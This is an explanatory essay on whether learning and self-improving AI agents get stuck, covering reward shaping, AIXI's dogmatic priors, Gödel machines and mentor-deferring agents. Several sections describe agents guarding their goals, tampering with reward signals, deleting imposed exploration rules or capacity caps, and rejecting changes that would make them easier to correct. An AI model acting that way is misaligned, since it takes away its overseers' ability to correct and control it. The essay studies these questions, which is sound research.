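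Unlike the agent broolucks described, the optimal agent doesn't treat its early optimum as the global one after it stops exploring. With d = 0.9, it still assigns a 1 in 17 chance that the abandoned option is better, and it would go back if trying that option required a smaller sacrifice or if it came to care more about the distant future. The program that had decided against large changes has not recorded any such probability, so a smaller sacrifice alone would not change its choice.

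## Whether it is the estimate or the goal that has changed

A* may badly misestimate the length of a road, but it always searches for the shortest route, so all its mistakes are about facts. However, broolucks wrote that a system might lower the *utility* of unexplored regions, and utility normally means what an agent wants, not what it predicts. If only the system's predictions are wrong, it has a reason to correct them, but if its goal has changed, it has no error to correct.

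### Three meanings of "lowered utility"

Suppose the climber never crosses the river, and someone says that the far side has low utility for her. This could mean that her value estimate is too low. She wants height, but her map lists a 3,000-meter mountain there as 400 meters. It could also mean that her model of reward is wrong. The guide on the radio would praise her most for climbing that mountain, but she concluded early on that he only praises climbs on her own side. Or it could mean that her utility function has changed, so that she now dislikes the far side for its own sake.

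As with the oak trees, the low estimate is an error by her own standard, but the dislike is not. Whether her wrong theory about the guide is also an error by that standard depends on what she uses it for. If she wants praise, the theory is a false belief about how to get it. But if the theory has become her own taste, she wants to climb on her side of the river and doesn't care that he would praise something else.

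These two attitudes can lead to opposite choices. Suppose two agents have the same learned model of reward, which gives 6 to a known option and 2 to an unexplored one. Both agents know there is a 10 percent chance that the model is wrong and the unexplored option brings a reward of 10. Each has 100 choices left, and trying the unexplored option once would show whether the model is wrong.

The first agent aims at reward. If the model is wrong, this agent gains 4 on each of the 99 later choices, so its expected later gain from trying is 0.1 × 99 × 4 = 39.6. The try itself loses 3.2 on average, so the agent tries. The other agent aims at whatever its present model scores highly. It foresees that a reward of 10 would make the training process rewrite the model, and that it would then spend 99 choices on something worth only 2 by its present measure. It therefore expects to lose 39.6 on the later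 choices, so it doesn't try.

Until one of them notices that it could run this test, the two agents behave identically.

### A penalty that the agent gets back

In one well-studied case, there is an exact distinction between a lowered estimate and a changed goal. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, can be very slow when rewards are rare, so programmers often add extra rewards to guide the learner. They call this shaping. The learner may then pursue the extra rewards instead of the original task.

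Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are always safe. The programmer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = d × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where d is the discount factor. A negative potential works like a deposit, which the agent pays when it enters a place and gets back when it leaves.

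Suppose there is no discounting (d = 1) and the agent stands in a hall with two doors. It earns a reward of 6 if it leaves the building through the known room and 10 if it leaves through the unexplored room. The programmer sets the potential of the unexplored room to −8 and all other potentials to 0. Entering that room then reduces the agent's total reward by 8, and leaving it increases the total by 8.

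| Penalty for the unexplored room | Total through the known room | Total through the unexplored room | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 | Unexplored |
| 8 on entry, refunded on exit | 6 | −8 + 10 + 8 = 10 | Unexplored |
| 8 on entry, no refund | 6 | −8 + 10 = 2 | Known |

The refunded penalty doesn't change which choice is best, but the unrefunded one does. This holds for any number of rooms. Along any route, the agent gains each place's potential on arrival and loses it on departure, so only the potentials of the start and the end affect the total. If all routes share a start and every exit has potential 0, shaping changes all their totals by the same amount. With discounting, the terms still cancel because the factor d makes up for the one-step delay between arrival and departure.

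For the same reason, an agent can't gain extra reward by walking in circles. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to extra rewards that lack this form. For example, a robot that gets a point for every step toward a door, and loses nothing for steps away from it, can earn points forever by pacing back and forth.

They also proved a converse. Unless one knows more about the environment, any other change to the rewards may alter which option is best, apart from rescalings that never do. Not every such change will alter it. An unrefunded penalty of 3 would leave the unexplored room at 7, which is still better than 6, so the agent's best choice would stay the same even though its goal had changed.

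### The same penalty as a set of first guesses

A refunded penalty doesn't change what is best, but it can still keep a learner from finding it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011), a note first published in 2003, proves that this kind of shaping has the same effect as a particular choice of starting estimates. The proof concerns learners that store an estimate, called a Q-value, of the future reward from taking each action in each situation. One learner receives the shaping rewards. The other doesn't, but its Q-values in each situation start higher by Φ, or lower where Φ is negative. If both have the same experiences, their Q-values change by the same amounts, and they make the same choices as long as they choose by comparing the Q-values within a situation, as almost all such learners do.

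In the building, a refundable charge of 8 is therefore equivalent to lowering the starting guess for the exit from the unexplored room by 8. Suppose all the starting guesses are an optimistic 12 before this adjustment. After each move, the learner replaces its estimate for that move with the reward it received plus the highest estimate among the moves now available. It always takes the door with the higher estimate and breaks the first tie in favor of the unexplored room.

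| Round | Room the learner enters | Estimate for the known room's door afterward | Estimate for the unexplored room's door afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unexplored | 12 | 4 |
| 2 | Known | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | Known | 6 | 4 |
| 4 and later | Known | 6 | 4 |

In round 1, the learner that pays the charge calculates −8 + 12 = 4 for the door, and the learner with the lower starting guess calculates 0 + 4 = 4. Both then collect 10 at the exit. This changes their estimate for the exit, but they would update their estimate for the door only on a second visit, which they never make. So both learners have received the 10 in the best room, but they still choose 6 from then on. Without the charge or the lowered guess, they would have settled on the unexplored room.

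A second visit would correct the low estimate for the door by raising it to 10. If the programmer keeps the penalty instead of refunding it, the goal has changed, and more experience only confirms the change, because the second visit and every later one give −8 + 10 = 2.

An error in the estimate alone could take so long to correct that it outlasts any real system, even if nothing makes it permanent in principle. Wiewiora notes that when starting values are too low, the time a learner needs to reach a goal even once may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. With optimistic starting values and no randomness in the environment, the time grows only polynomially. For comparison, 50² is 2,500, while 2^50 is about 10^15.

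Low starting values have an advantage when the programmer's guesses are good. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a 25-by-25 grid where the potentials equal the true values. The best starting value for every move is slightly below what the best moves turn out to be worth. Once the learner finds a best move, its estimate for that move rises above the rest, so it doesn't need to check the others.

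The equivalence holds only under conditions that *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls unrealistically strict, including that both learners have the same sequence of experiences. Wiewiora's proof also assumes a table with a separate entry for each action in each situation. A neural network has no such table, and training that changes its estimate for one situation usually changes its estimates for similar ones. It is therefore harder to distinguish the estimate from the goal in a large modern system than in the building.

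### Which agents would rewrite their own goals

If a system's goal really has changed, it may try to keep the new one. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have a "drive" to preserve their goals, meaning a tendency that is present unless designers explicitly counteract it. A goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system also pursue it, so the system has a reason to keep it. If the climber wants height, she will refuse a pill that would make her want oak trees, because she would climb less after taking it.

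By the same reasoning, she should accept a better map, because it would help her reach higher ground. Omohundro's argument therefore suggests that a changed goal would be permanent, but that an agent would have a motive to correct its estimates.

Humans don't always guard their goals. A commenter in the 2013 thread said that their own goals had changed massively, for example in puberty, and that they had done nothing to stop it. After a breakup, they would try to care less about the other person. The commenter on the other side asked whether the first would agree to a procedure that made the sight of someone they loved intolerable. The breakup example is compatible with Omohundro's argument, because a person with many desires may want to get rid of one that frustrates the others. Puberty is a better counterexample, though children can hardly foresee or prevent it.

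Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their example, an intelligent agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score of 1.

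Suppose d = 0.9, so that a score of 1 on every future move is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The agent now averages 0.5 per move, which is worth 5. After the rewrite, it would no longer care about chess and would average 0.1 by the original measure, which is worth 1.

| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of rewriting | Value of not rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at the time | 10 | 5 |
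| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming that it will go on acting as it does now | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, predicting how the rewrite will change its actions | 1 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses to rewrite its goal. Everitt and colleagues proved that if it starts out choosing optimally, every change it makes to itself will leave its choices optimal by its original utility function. It may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

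The system broolucks described reasons like the realistic agent, because it uses its present reward model to judge a change to that model. Everitt and colleagues' theorem therefore supports that step of the argument if the model serves as the system's utility function, but not if the model is only a belief about something else the system wants. In that case, a realistic agent can expect to get more of what it wants by improving its beliefs.

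However, Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may also modify itself to stop exploring, and this could make an error in its estimates permanent. Suppose programmers force the agent to take an unexplored option once in every 20 choices. The agent estimates the option's value at 2 and its usual choice's at 6, so the rule seems to lower the average value of its choices by 0.2. If it is sure of its estimates, it will delete the rule. Its goal will stay the same, but without the rule it won't discover that the unexplored option is worth 10. If it is unsure, it will keep as much exploration as its doubts justify, which could be less than the programmers wanted.

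### The dopamine drip and the blackboard robot

If someone wants pleasure above all but refuses a dopamine drip because they expect it to be dull, their estimate is wrong, and good information should change their mind. But in the second of the longer answers in the thread, broolucks described a person who knows that the drip would be rewarding and refuses anyway. This person has no false belief about the drip. We could call the refusal a mistake only if we assumed that people really aim at dopamine, and the refusal is evidence that they don't.

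The blackboard example is about a machine, so its parts are easier to separate. Trainers press a reward button whenever a robot arm writes a prime number on a blackboard. Later, the robot finds out that it could press the button itself. Two commenters disagreed about what it would do.

One pointed out that the training program is separate from the robot's model. The training program understands nothing and only adjusts the model. The model describes how the arm and the chalk move and includes a way of reading digits and a test for primes. The robot chooses the movements that score highest by this model. Pressing the button puts no primes on the blackboard, so it scores nothing. If the robot foresees that a press would cause the training program to alter its model, it will expect fewer primes and avoid the button. It might even write on the blackboard to ask that nobody push its arm against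 the button.

The other commenter assumed that training continues. If the trainers start to reward square numbers, the robot will learn to write squares. If someone knocks its arm into the button, training will strengthen that movement. This commenter concluded that the robot values reward for its own sake and writes primes only to get it. A self-improving AI would find out about the button even without the accident, since it can inspect and edit itself.

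Both accepted that training would reinforce an accidental press. They disagreed about what the robot aims at before the first press, which is also where the two agents with the same reward model differ. In principle, we could test this by putting the button just out of reach, explaining what it does, and giving the robot a lever that moves the button closer. A robot that aims at reward would pull the lever, and one that aims at primes would leave it alone or push the button farther away.

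The first commenter also objected that a robot that wanted the signal itself would have no reason to stop at the button. It could go on to the wire, then to the memory cells that store the signal, then to the code that reads those cells, until it no longer maximized anything. Everitt and colleagues' results suggest where it might stop. If a realistic agent's utility function is the reward it receives, it may well tamper with the incoming signal, which their theorem doesn't rule out. But it would not rewrite the code that evaluates the signal, because a future self with a different measure might neglect the signal. Only the hedonistic agent would rewrite that code too. In actual hardware, though, it may not be obvious where the signal ends and the evaluation begins.

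### A drug judged in advance

In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes compares the reward button to an addictive drug and adds that merely learning that either one exists doesn't create the craving. This is because the agent chooses a plan using its current value function, which is its learned way of scoring plans. Training adjusts that function only after the agent has carried out the plan, to fit the reward it received.

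Suppose the drug would bring a reward of 10 and an ordinary day brings 6, but the agent's value function estimates the drug's value at −5. The agent declines the drug and gets 6, and the estimate stays at −5. If someone secretly gives it a few doses, the estimate rises toward 10 and the agent starts to look for more.

The −5 is wrong by 15 as a forecast of reward, but the agent also uses it to decide whether it wants the drug. Programmers build a value function as an estimate, but the agent uses it as a utility function when making a choice. This explains much of the confusion over "utility" in the thread. A programmer who meant the agent to pursue reward will see the −5 as a bad forecast, while the agent may see it as a sensible reason not to become an addict. Some people with an alcohol problem even take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, to bring the reward into line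 with their judgment that they shouldn't drink.

The refusal lasts only as long as nobody gives the agent a dose. If the chance of an accidental dose is 1 percent each year, the agent has a 37 percent chance of avoiding one for a century and almost no chance of avoiding one for a thousand years. To stay as it is "for good", it would have to protect itself actively, as a realistic agent with enough foresight might.

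It's also unclear how firmly a few doses would fix the new desire. A commenter replied to Byrnes that addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, and that an intelligent agent might treat the craving as foreign to its other goals and remove it. Byrnes answered that people have many competing drives, while his proposal would first switch off the agent's other drives. In an agent that keeps them, early experience with the button may fix the desire less firmly.

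### Whether training makes an agent want reward

The alignment researcher Alex Turner defended a general version of the first commenter's view in "Reward is not the optimization target", a 2022 LessWrong post. According to Turner, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behavior, rather than determining what the agent wants. In his example, a trainer presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a bin. The AI's computations at that moment are probably about trash, so each press strengthens them. If the AI later learns how the button works and considers pressing it, it decides using those same computations, which give it no reason to press.

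If Turner is right, an agent that ignores the button has its own goal, which broolucks called Z, and that goal never included the button. The agent is therefore not stuck in a local optimum of its own utility.

One objection is that some agents are designed to choose the plan they predict will bring the most reward. AIXI is defined this way, so the results about AIXI-like agents seizing their reward don't conflict with Turner's argument, which is about what training produces. Another objection is that training can strengthen thoughts about reward as well as thoughts about trash. Byrnes expects this to happen if the agent can see someone press the button just before each reward, because the press is then the most obvious thing for it to learn to want. Even then, the agent would want someone to press the button and might not care about the signal inside its own circuits.

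The second blackboard commenter's argument also applies here. A capable system that explores, or that reads its own code, will eventually find the reward mechanism, and training will reinforce whatever it does there that brings reward. Turner could reply that the system's present aims determine whether it goes near the mechanism, just as people stay away from drugs they know to be addictive. That seems right for a system that understands the risk and has firm aims, but less so for one that tries things at random early in training.

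Turner's argument shows that training a system with reward doesn't necessarily make it want reward. Some trained systems might still want it, and Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* reports various signs of "fitness-seeking" motives in AI models, a category that includes wanting a high score from a grader.

### How an estimate can become a goal

In the thread, broolucks also described how a low estimate could turn into a changed goal. After walling off part of the search space, the system would "set up a utility function for itself which enshrines the current minimum as global". This would be like the climber copying the heights on her map into a list of how much she values each place. The 400 meters across the river would then be a measure of how much she wants to go there rather than a guess about height, and a later survey showing 3,000 meters would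 not change it. Yudkowsky's objection covers only what counts as an error by the AI's own utility, so it would apply before she copied the figures but not afterward.

Omohundro argued that self-improving systems will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. To do this, a system has to decide which parts of itself are goals and which are beliefs, and training may not have separated the two. The first blackboard commenter noted that the robot's learned model contains both its picture of the world and its measure of success.

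An agent that can tell its estimate from its goal has a strong reason to keep them separate. With 100 choices left and a 10 percent chance that its model was wrong, the reward-seeking agent expected to gain 36.4 from testing the unexplored option, and it would lose that gain by turning the model into its goal. An ignorant agent would see no difference and might make the change by accident, as might a system that has only ever had a single score for each option. Such a system will write down 3,000 if it explores the far side of the river before recording its goals, but if it records them first, it will write down 400 and then have Omohundro's reason to protect that figure.

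## Whether an ideal reasoner would escape

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent with unlimited computing power, may stay on a mediocre path indefinitely, even though it makes no errors of calculation and its goal never changes. In the 2013 thread, broolucks argued that a system excludes parts of its search space because it lacks the computing power to examine them, and so needlessly granted that AIXI would not get stuck.

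### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It doesn't know what kind of world it is in. It therefore considers every world that a computer program could generate, and gives each world ν a prior weight w(ν) above zero. Its prediction is the weighted mixture of all their predictions:

ξ = Σ w(ν) × ν

The weights usually favor simple worlds. One standard choice is w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. A world with a 10-bit description gets 1,024 times the weight of a world with a 20-bit description. After each step, AIXI applies Bayes' rule, which shifts weight toward the worlds that best predicted what it saw. It then calculates the discounted future reward the mixture predicts for every possible policy (a rule for choosing actions) and takes the action that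 the best policy prescribes.

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so there are many versions of AIXI, each with its own prior. In pure prediction, such as guessing the next digit of a sequence, a bad prior leads to only a limited number of mistakes, because the predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed. AIXI, however, sees the consequences only of actions it takes. According to Leike and Hutter, it learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, but generally not those of actions it never tries.

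### A prior that AIXI never corrects

Leike and Hutter proved that for any policy π that a computer could carry out, such as "do nothing", and any small positive number ε, there is a mixture ξ′ that makes AIXI follow π for as long as π's predicted future reward V stays above ε. An ordinary mixture ξ makes this prediction, and V is scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step gives V = 1. Like ξ, ξ′ gives every computable world some weight. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior.

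The proof adds a world ν that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The dogmatic mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative weights. The normalized weights are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. If the agent deviates, ν contributes nothing and ξ contributes at most its full weight, so deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following π is worth V, which is more than ε. With ε = 0.25, for example, the agent stays 80 percent sure while following π that deviating leads to hell, and values deviating at no more than 0.2.

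This can make AIXI perform worse than random guessing. Suppose AIXI receives a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third digit right. With a dogmatic prior for π, AIXI gets a third of the digits right, while random guessing would get half on average.

The proof treats the mixture ξ as if it were one of the possible worlds. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) avoids this by adding a second version of every world, which behaves identically under π but punishes any deviation, and giving it far more prior weight than the original.

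### A step that the agent can't take back

A smaller example shows why the agent stays. Suppose it earns 0.5 at every step on its present path, which it can leave but not rejoin. If it leaves, then with probability q it earns 0 at every later step, and otherwise it earns 1 at every later step. Leaving is worth 1 − q per step on average, so the agent leaves only if q is below 0.5. At q = 0.6, leaving is worth 0.4 per step, so the agent stays.

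Greater patience doesn't change this, because discounting multiplies both 0.5 and 0.4 by the same factor. A patient agent that could reverse its choice was willing to test an option with only a 1 percent chance of being good. Here the choice is irreversible, and even the most patient agent declines a 40 percent chance, because a bad result would last as long as a good one.

Nothing the agent sees on its present path changes q either. Whether leaving is good or bad, the path pays 0.5 with certainty, so Bayes' rule gives

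0.6 × 1 / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.6

after one step and after a billion. If leaving would have paid 1, the agent loses half the reward it could have had, without ever reasoning badly.

More computation would not change the agent's decision, because it has already worked out that leaving is worth 0.4 and staying is worth 0.5. To leave, it needs different evidence or a different prior. Suppose it reads an encouraging report about leaving, and such a report is twice as likely to appear if leaving is good. The odds that leaving is bad fall from 3:2 to 3:4, so q falls to about 0.43. Leaving is now worth 0.57, so the agent leaves. It would also leave if it had started with q = 0.4, or if its present path came to be worth less than 0.4.

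A fully dogmatic prior makes even the report useless. The punishing world ν produces the same observations as the ordinary mixture, including reports, so the agent expects the same report whether or not deviating leads to hell. The agent would abandon π only if its prospects on π became very poor, or if something forced it to deviate and it found that hell didn't follow.

A human with a more sensible prior might see immediately that the agent should leave, and might be right. AIXI would reason far better than the human and still stay, so Yudkowsky's objection about errors that are obvious to us doesn't hold for every possible prior. But this case also differs from the one broolucks described, because the agent's prior was dogmatic from the start and the agent didn't lower the value of the other path as it went along. And like the optimal learners that gave up on a good option, it knows that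 its own path may not be the best one.

### When experience ends the search

Some of the optimal learners permanently abandoned a good option because of bad luck. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an ideal agent can also abandon an option that becomes good only later. Their example uses a simplified relative of AIXI. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability one half to the second action never giving a reward, and divides the other half among all possible values of i, with less for later ones. Its discount factor is 0.9.

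At the first step, trying the second action is worthwhile. It has a 25 percent chance of already yielding a reward, so a single try is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875 on the scale where never trying is worth 0.5. But suppose the agent tries at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that the action will ever yield a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying and will never discover a reward that starts at step 150.

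Here the agent could return to the safe action after every try, and it had no prior that predicted hell if it explored. It stopped trying the option because the option was bad the last time it tried. A self-improving AI's idea for a new version of itself might likewise fail early and become excellent after other parts have changed. As before, a more patient agent would keep trying for longer.

### How far the dogmatic prior reaches

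Leike and Hutter built their prior to cause trouble, and they regard the programming language behind it as unnatural, but it is hard to exclude such languages by a general rule. One proposed rule, to accept only languages into which programs from a standard language are easy to translate, does little to exclude this one, because programs need only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits to run on the dogmatic machine. That is 2 bits for ε = 0.25 and 20 bits for ε of one in a million. Translating in the other direction requires a description of π, which can be short if π is simple. Any such rule also needs a standard language to start from. Markus Müller tried to find a natural one by letting universal machines simulate each other and looking for a stable distribution over them, but no such distribution exists.

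The result also applies to other Bayesian agents that maximize expected reward, as long as their prior can be weighted freely. One exception is an agent that cares only about its next reward, because later punishment can't deter it. AIXI with this horizon does succeed at predicting sequences. A Bayesian agent also learns to act optimally if it knows that every situation is reachable from every other and it looks further and further ahead as time passes. No hell is possible in such an environment, so the agent can recover from any mistake.

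Given these exceptions, the conclusion is only that perfect reasoning doesn't guarantee escape when some steps are irreversible or when the agent discounts the future enough to stop exploring. The theorem doesn't establish how often either would happen under a reasonable prior.

### A machine that proves its improvements

AIXI never rewrites itself, but the ideal agent Schmidhuber designed in *Gödel Machines* (2003) does. He claimed that its changes are globally optimal, with "no local maxima". If this were true without qualification, broolucks would be wrong about at least one kind of self-improving AI.

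A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms, which are statements the machine takes as given. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's starting code, the resources its actions use, its assumptions about the world, and its utility function u. The machine works in the following steps.

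1. The proof searcher writes a candidate program that would change the machine's code.
2. It looks for a proof that running this program now would yield more expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing the search.
3. If it finds one, the machine runs the program, which may rewrite anything, including the proof searcher.
4. Whatever code now exists continues from there.

The comparison in step 2 stops the machine from taking the first small improvement it finds. Suppose a change would raise its expected total reward from 100 to 110 but delete the proof searcher, while searching further would lead to 130 on average. Leaving the code alone is worth 130, so there is no valid proof that the change is better, and the machine keeps searching.

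Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem generalizes this. If the axioms are consistent, then for any formal utility function, every change the machine makes has a higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative. This is because the machine can either make the change or continue searching, and the value of continuing already includes every alternative it might find later. If one of these made waiting the better choice, the machine could not have proved that making the change was better.

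"Globally optimal" therefore describes the choice between changing now and waiting. It doesn't mean the machine finds the best program in the whole search space. Schmidhuber points out that even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove useful. Some useful changes have no proof from the given axioms, and a machine with limited time won't find every proof that exists. He argues that humans couldn't do much about an unprovable improvement either. But humans often adopt a change because it worked when they tried it, even if they didn't expect much from it beforehand.

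The theorem also depends on the axioms about the world. Suppose these include the bet from the earlier example with q = 0.6. Then a change that makes the machine leave its path is worth 0.4 per step, and staying is worth 0.5. The machine can prove that leaving is worse, so it stays, which is consistent with the theorem. It may add its observations to its proofs, but nothing it observes on the path is evidence about q. It may also replace its axioms with theorems that follow from them, but those theorems can't provide a better value of q.

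The machine may also change its utility function only if the new one is better by the standard of the old one. The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues judges changes to its goals the same way. If the machine starts with broolucks' derived goal Z as its utility function, it will use Z to judge every proposal to replace Z.

A Gödel machine could even make an early error harder to correct. Schmidhuber notes that in some worlds, the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible, and that the machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. If the axioms describe the world correctly, it loses nothing. If they overlook a better option, the machine has removed the part of itself that might have used later evidence to find it. (Practical programs named after the Gödel machine test their changes instead of proving them useful.)

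### The price of always continuing to explore

An agent can guarantee that it never settles for less than it could get, but only by exploring even when it calculates that it shouldn't. Cohen and colleagues use two definitions of success that Tor Lattimore and Hutter introduced, and AIXI meets neither. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable world, the value of its policy approaches the best value available from its current position. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the gap between those two values, averaged over time, goes to zero.

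One agent that meets the weaker standard uses Thompson sampling. It picks a world at random, weighted by its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that world were the real one, and then picks again. In the bet with q = 0.6, each pick has a 40 percent chance of being the world where leaving is good, in which case the agent leaves. The chance that it is still on the old path after ten picks is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. So it almost certainly leaves the path with a reward of 0.5, but leaving has a 60 percent chance of giving it 0 forever.

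Cohen and colleagues proved that this danger is general, assuming that the real world offers no "heaven", meaning no way to receive almost maximal reward forever. Under that assumption, any event will, with probability 1, either happen to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or become inaccessible to it. If the event is the agent's destruction, then the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the latter incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before it could no longer destroy itself.

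The proof resembles the dogmatic prior, except that the possible world rewards the agent for deviating instead of punishing it. Suppose the agent has tried some plan 1,000 times and would never try it again. Some computable world matches everything the agent has seen and will see, but in that world a 1,001st try would bring maximal reward forever. The agent would do badly there, so it is not asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep trying every plan whose opportunity keeps recurring. If each try of some plan has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 tries is at most 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

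A slightly weaker version of the theorem holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. Neither version sets a time limit, so an agent might run for a very long time before it tries something fatal. An asymptotically optimal agent also need not end up with the best option in the search space. The definition compares the agent only with what is possible from its current position, so an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal because no policy could do better there.

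Cohen and colleagues conclude that it may be reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested this, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous.

### An agent that expects the worst

Another way out is to let someone else take the risks of exploring. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, such as a human expert. It defers more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero.

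The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) also makes its own decisions more cautiously. It starts with the most probable world and adds the next most probable until their total probability exceeds a chosen level β. It then picks the policy with the best worst case across those worlds. With β = 0.95, it treats the bet as follows.

| Probability q that leaving is bad | Average value of leaving | Agent that maximizes expected reward | Pessimistic agent, β = 0.95 |
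|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Stays | Stays |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | Leaves | Stays |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Leaves | Stays |
| 0.04 | 0.96 | Leaves | Leaves |

At q = 0.1, the world where leaving is good has a probability of only 0.9, so the agent must also consider the bad world. The worst case of leaving is then 0, and the agent stays. At q = 0.04, the good world has a probability of 0.96, which exceeds 0.95, so the agent ignores the bad world.

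Without a mentor to call on, this agent would get stuck far more often than AIXI. At each step, it picks a possible world and a possible mentor at random according to its current probabilities. If that mentor would do better in that world than the agent's own worst case, by more than a random margin, the agent lets the real mentor choose. With q = 0.6, a 50 percent chance that the mentor would leave the path, and a margin drawn evenly from 0 to 2, the agent hands over control only if it picks the good world (probability 0.4), picks a mentor who would leave (0.5) and draws a margin below 0.5 (0.25). The chance of this is 0.05 per step. If the real mentor is willing to leave the path, the agent will probably leave it soon. If the mentor always stays, the agent learns this and hands over control less and less often.

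As with Mentee, Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and makes requests less and less often. They also proved that for any event below a chosen level of computational complexity, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to make it happen. The proof uses a world that matches the real one until the event happens and pays 0 from then on. The dogmatic prior uses the same construction, but here Cohen and Hutter want the agent to take that possibility seriously.

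The agent can still improve on its mentor by choosing better among the actions the mentor already takes. If the mentor flips a fair coin between an action that gives a reward of 1 and an action that gives a reward of ½, the agent will choose the better action more than half the time. But it has no guarantee of finding a better option that the mentor would never try. The agent is also idealized, since Cohen and Hutter have no practical algorithm for it except when the set of possible worlds is very simple.

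### Changes that damage the ability to learn

The agents discussed so far keep their ability to learn from evidence, even when they choose not to collect any. A self-improving AI might lose this ability by changing how it learns. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) call the conflict between useful changes and future learning the utility-learning tension, and they prove a condition for preserving the ability to learn.

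Their standard is a common one in learning theory. A task is learnable if, with enough examples, the learner will probably be approximately right about new cases, whatever distribution the examples come from. Learnability depends on the capacity of the models the learner can choose from, which is the largest number of cases they can label in every possible way. Suppose the models can produce every pattern of yes and no on 1,000 cases. After the learner has seen the answers to 500 of them, some models that fit all 500 will answer yes to any given remaining case and others will answer no, so the examples alone give the learner no reason to prefer either answer.

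A self-modifying agent can change its set of models. Wang and colleagues proved that the guarantee survives if and only if one fixed limit bounds the capacity of every model the agent could reach through changes it would accept. Without such a limit, the agent may accept larger and larger models, each of which looks like an improvement, until no amount of evidence is certain to be enough. Wang and colleagues propose that the agent accept a change only if it improves performance on held-out test data and keeps capacity below a fixed cap.

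In broolucks' argument, the system considers too few options, but here it allows so many that it can't use its evidence to distinguish between them. The guarantee covers even the worst possible distribution of examples, so learning can still succeed without it. Large neural networks often have enough capacity to memorize their training data, yet many do well on new cases. The cap may also exclude the best model.

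A follow-up, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), comes closer to what broolucks describes. It covers agents that remain competent but stop responding to correction. Such an agent might discard the concepts it would need to understand a correction, or give corrections less and less weight when it learns. It might also adopt a rule that rejects any change that would make it easier to correct. This last case is broolucks' scoring step, in which the system uses its present standard to judge a replacement for that standard.

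The experiment by Wang and colleagues offers only weak support. They trained a small classifier on artificial data and stopped one copy at a fixed limit on the total size of its updates, while another continued to 2.4 times that limit. Accuracy on ordinary test cases was almost the same, at 91.7 and 91.5 percent. When both copies then received the same corrective training, the one that had trained longer gained 0.0044 in accuracy and the other gained 0.0050. The first gain is about 12 percent smaller, but the reported spread around each figure is more than 0.003, several times the difference between them. Neither copy modified itself, so the experiment tested the effect of longer training, and they present it as a toy illustration.

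They also argue that a gate is useful only if the agent can't rewrite it, so the gate should be, for example, in protected hardware or run by an outside body that approves changes. Schmidhuber, by contrast, attributed his Gödel machine's optimality to its ability to rewrite all of its own software. A Gödel machine with a capacity cap in its code would delete the cap as soon as it proved that doing so would raise its expected utility. The proof would be valid even if the machine's axioms were wrong about the value of larger models.

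## How far early training fixes what a neural network becomes

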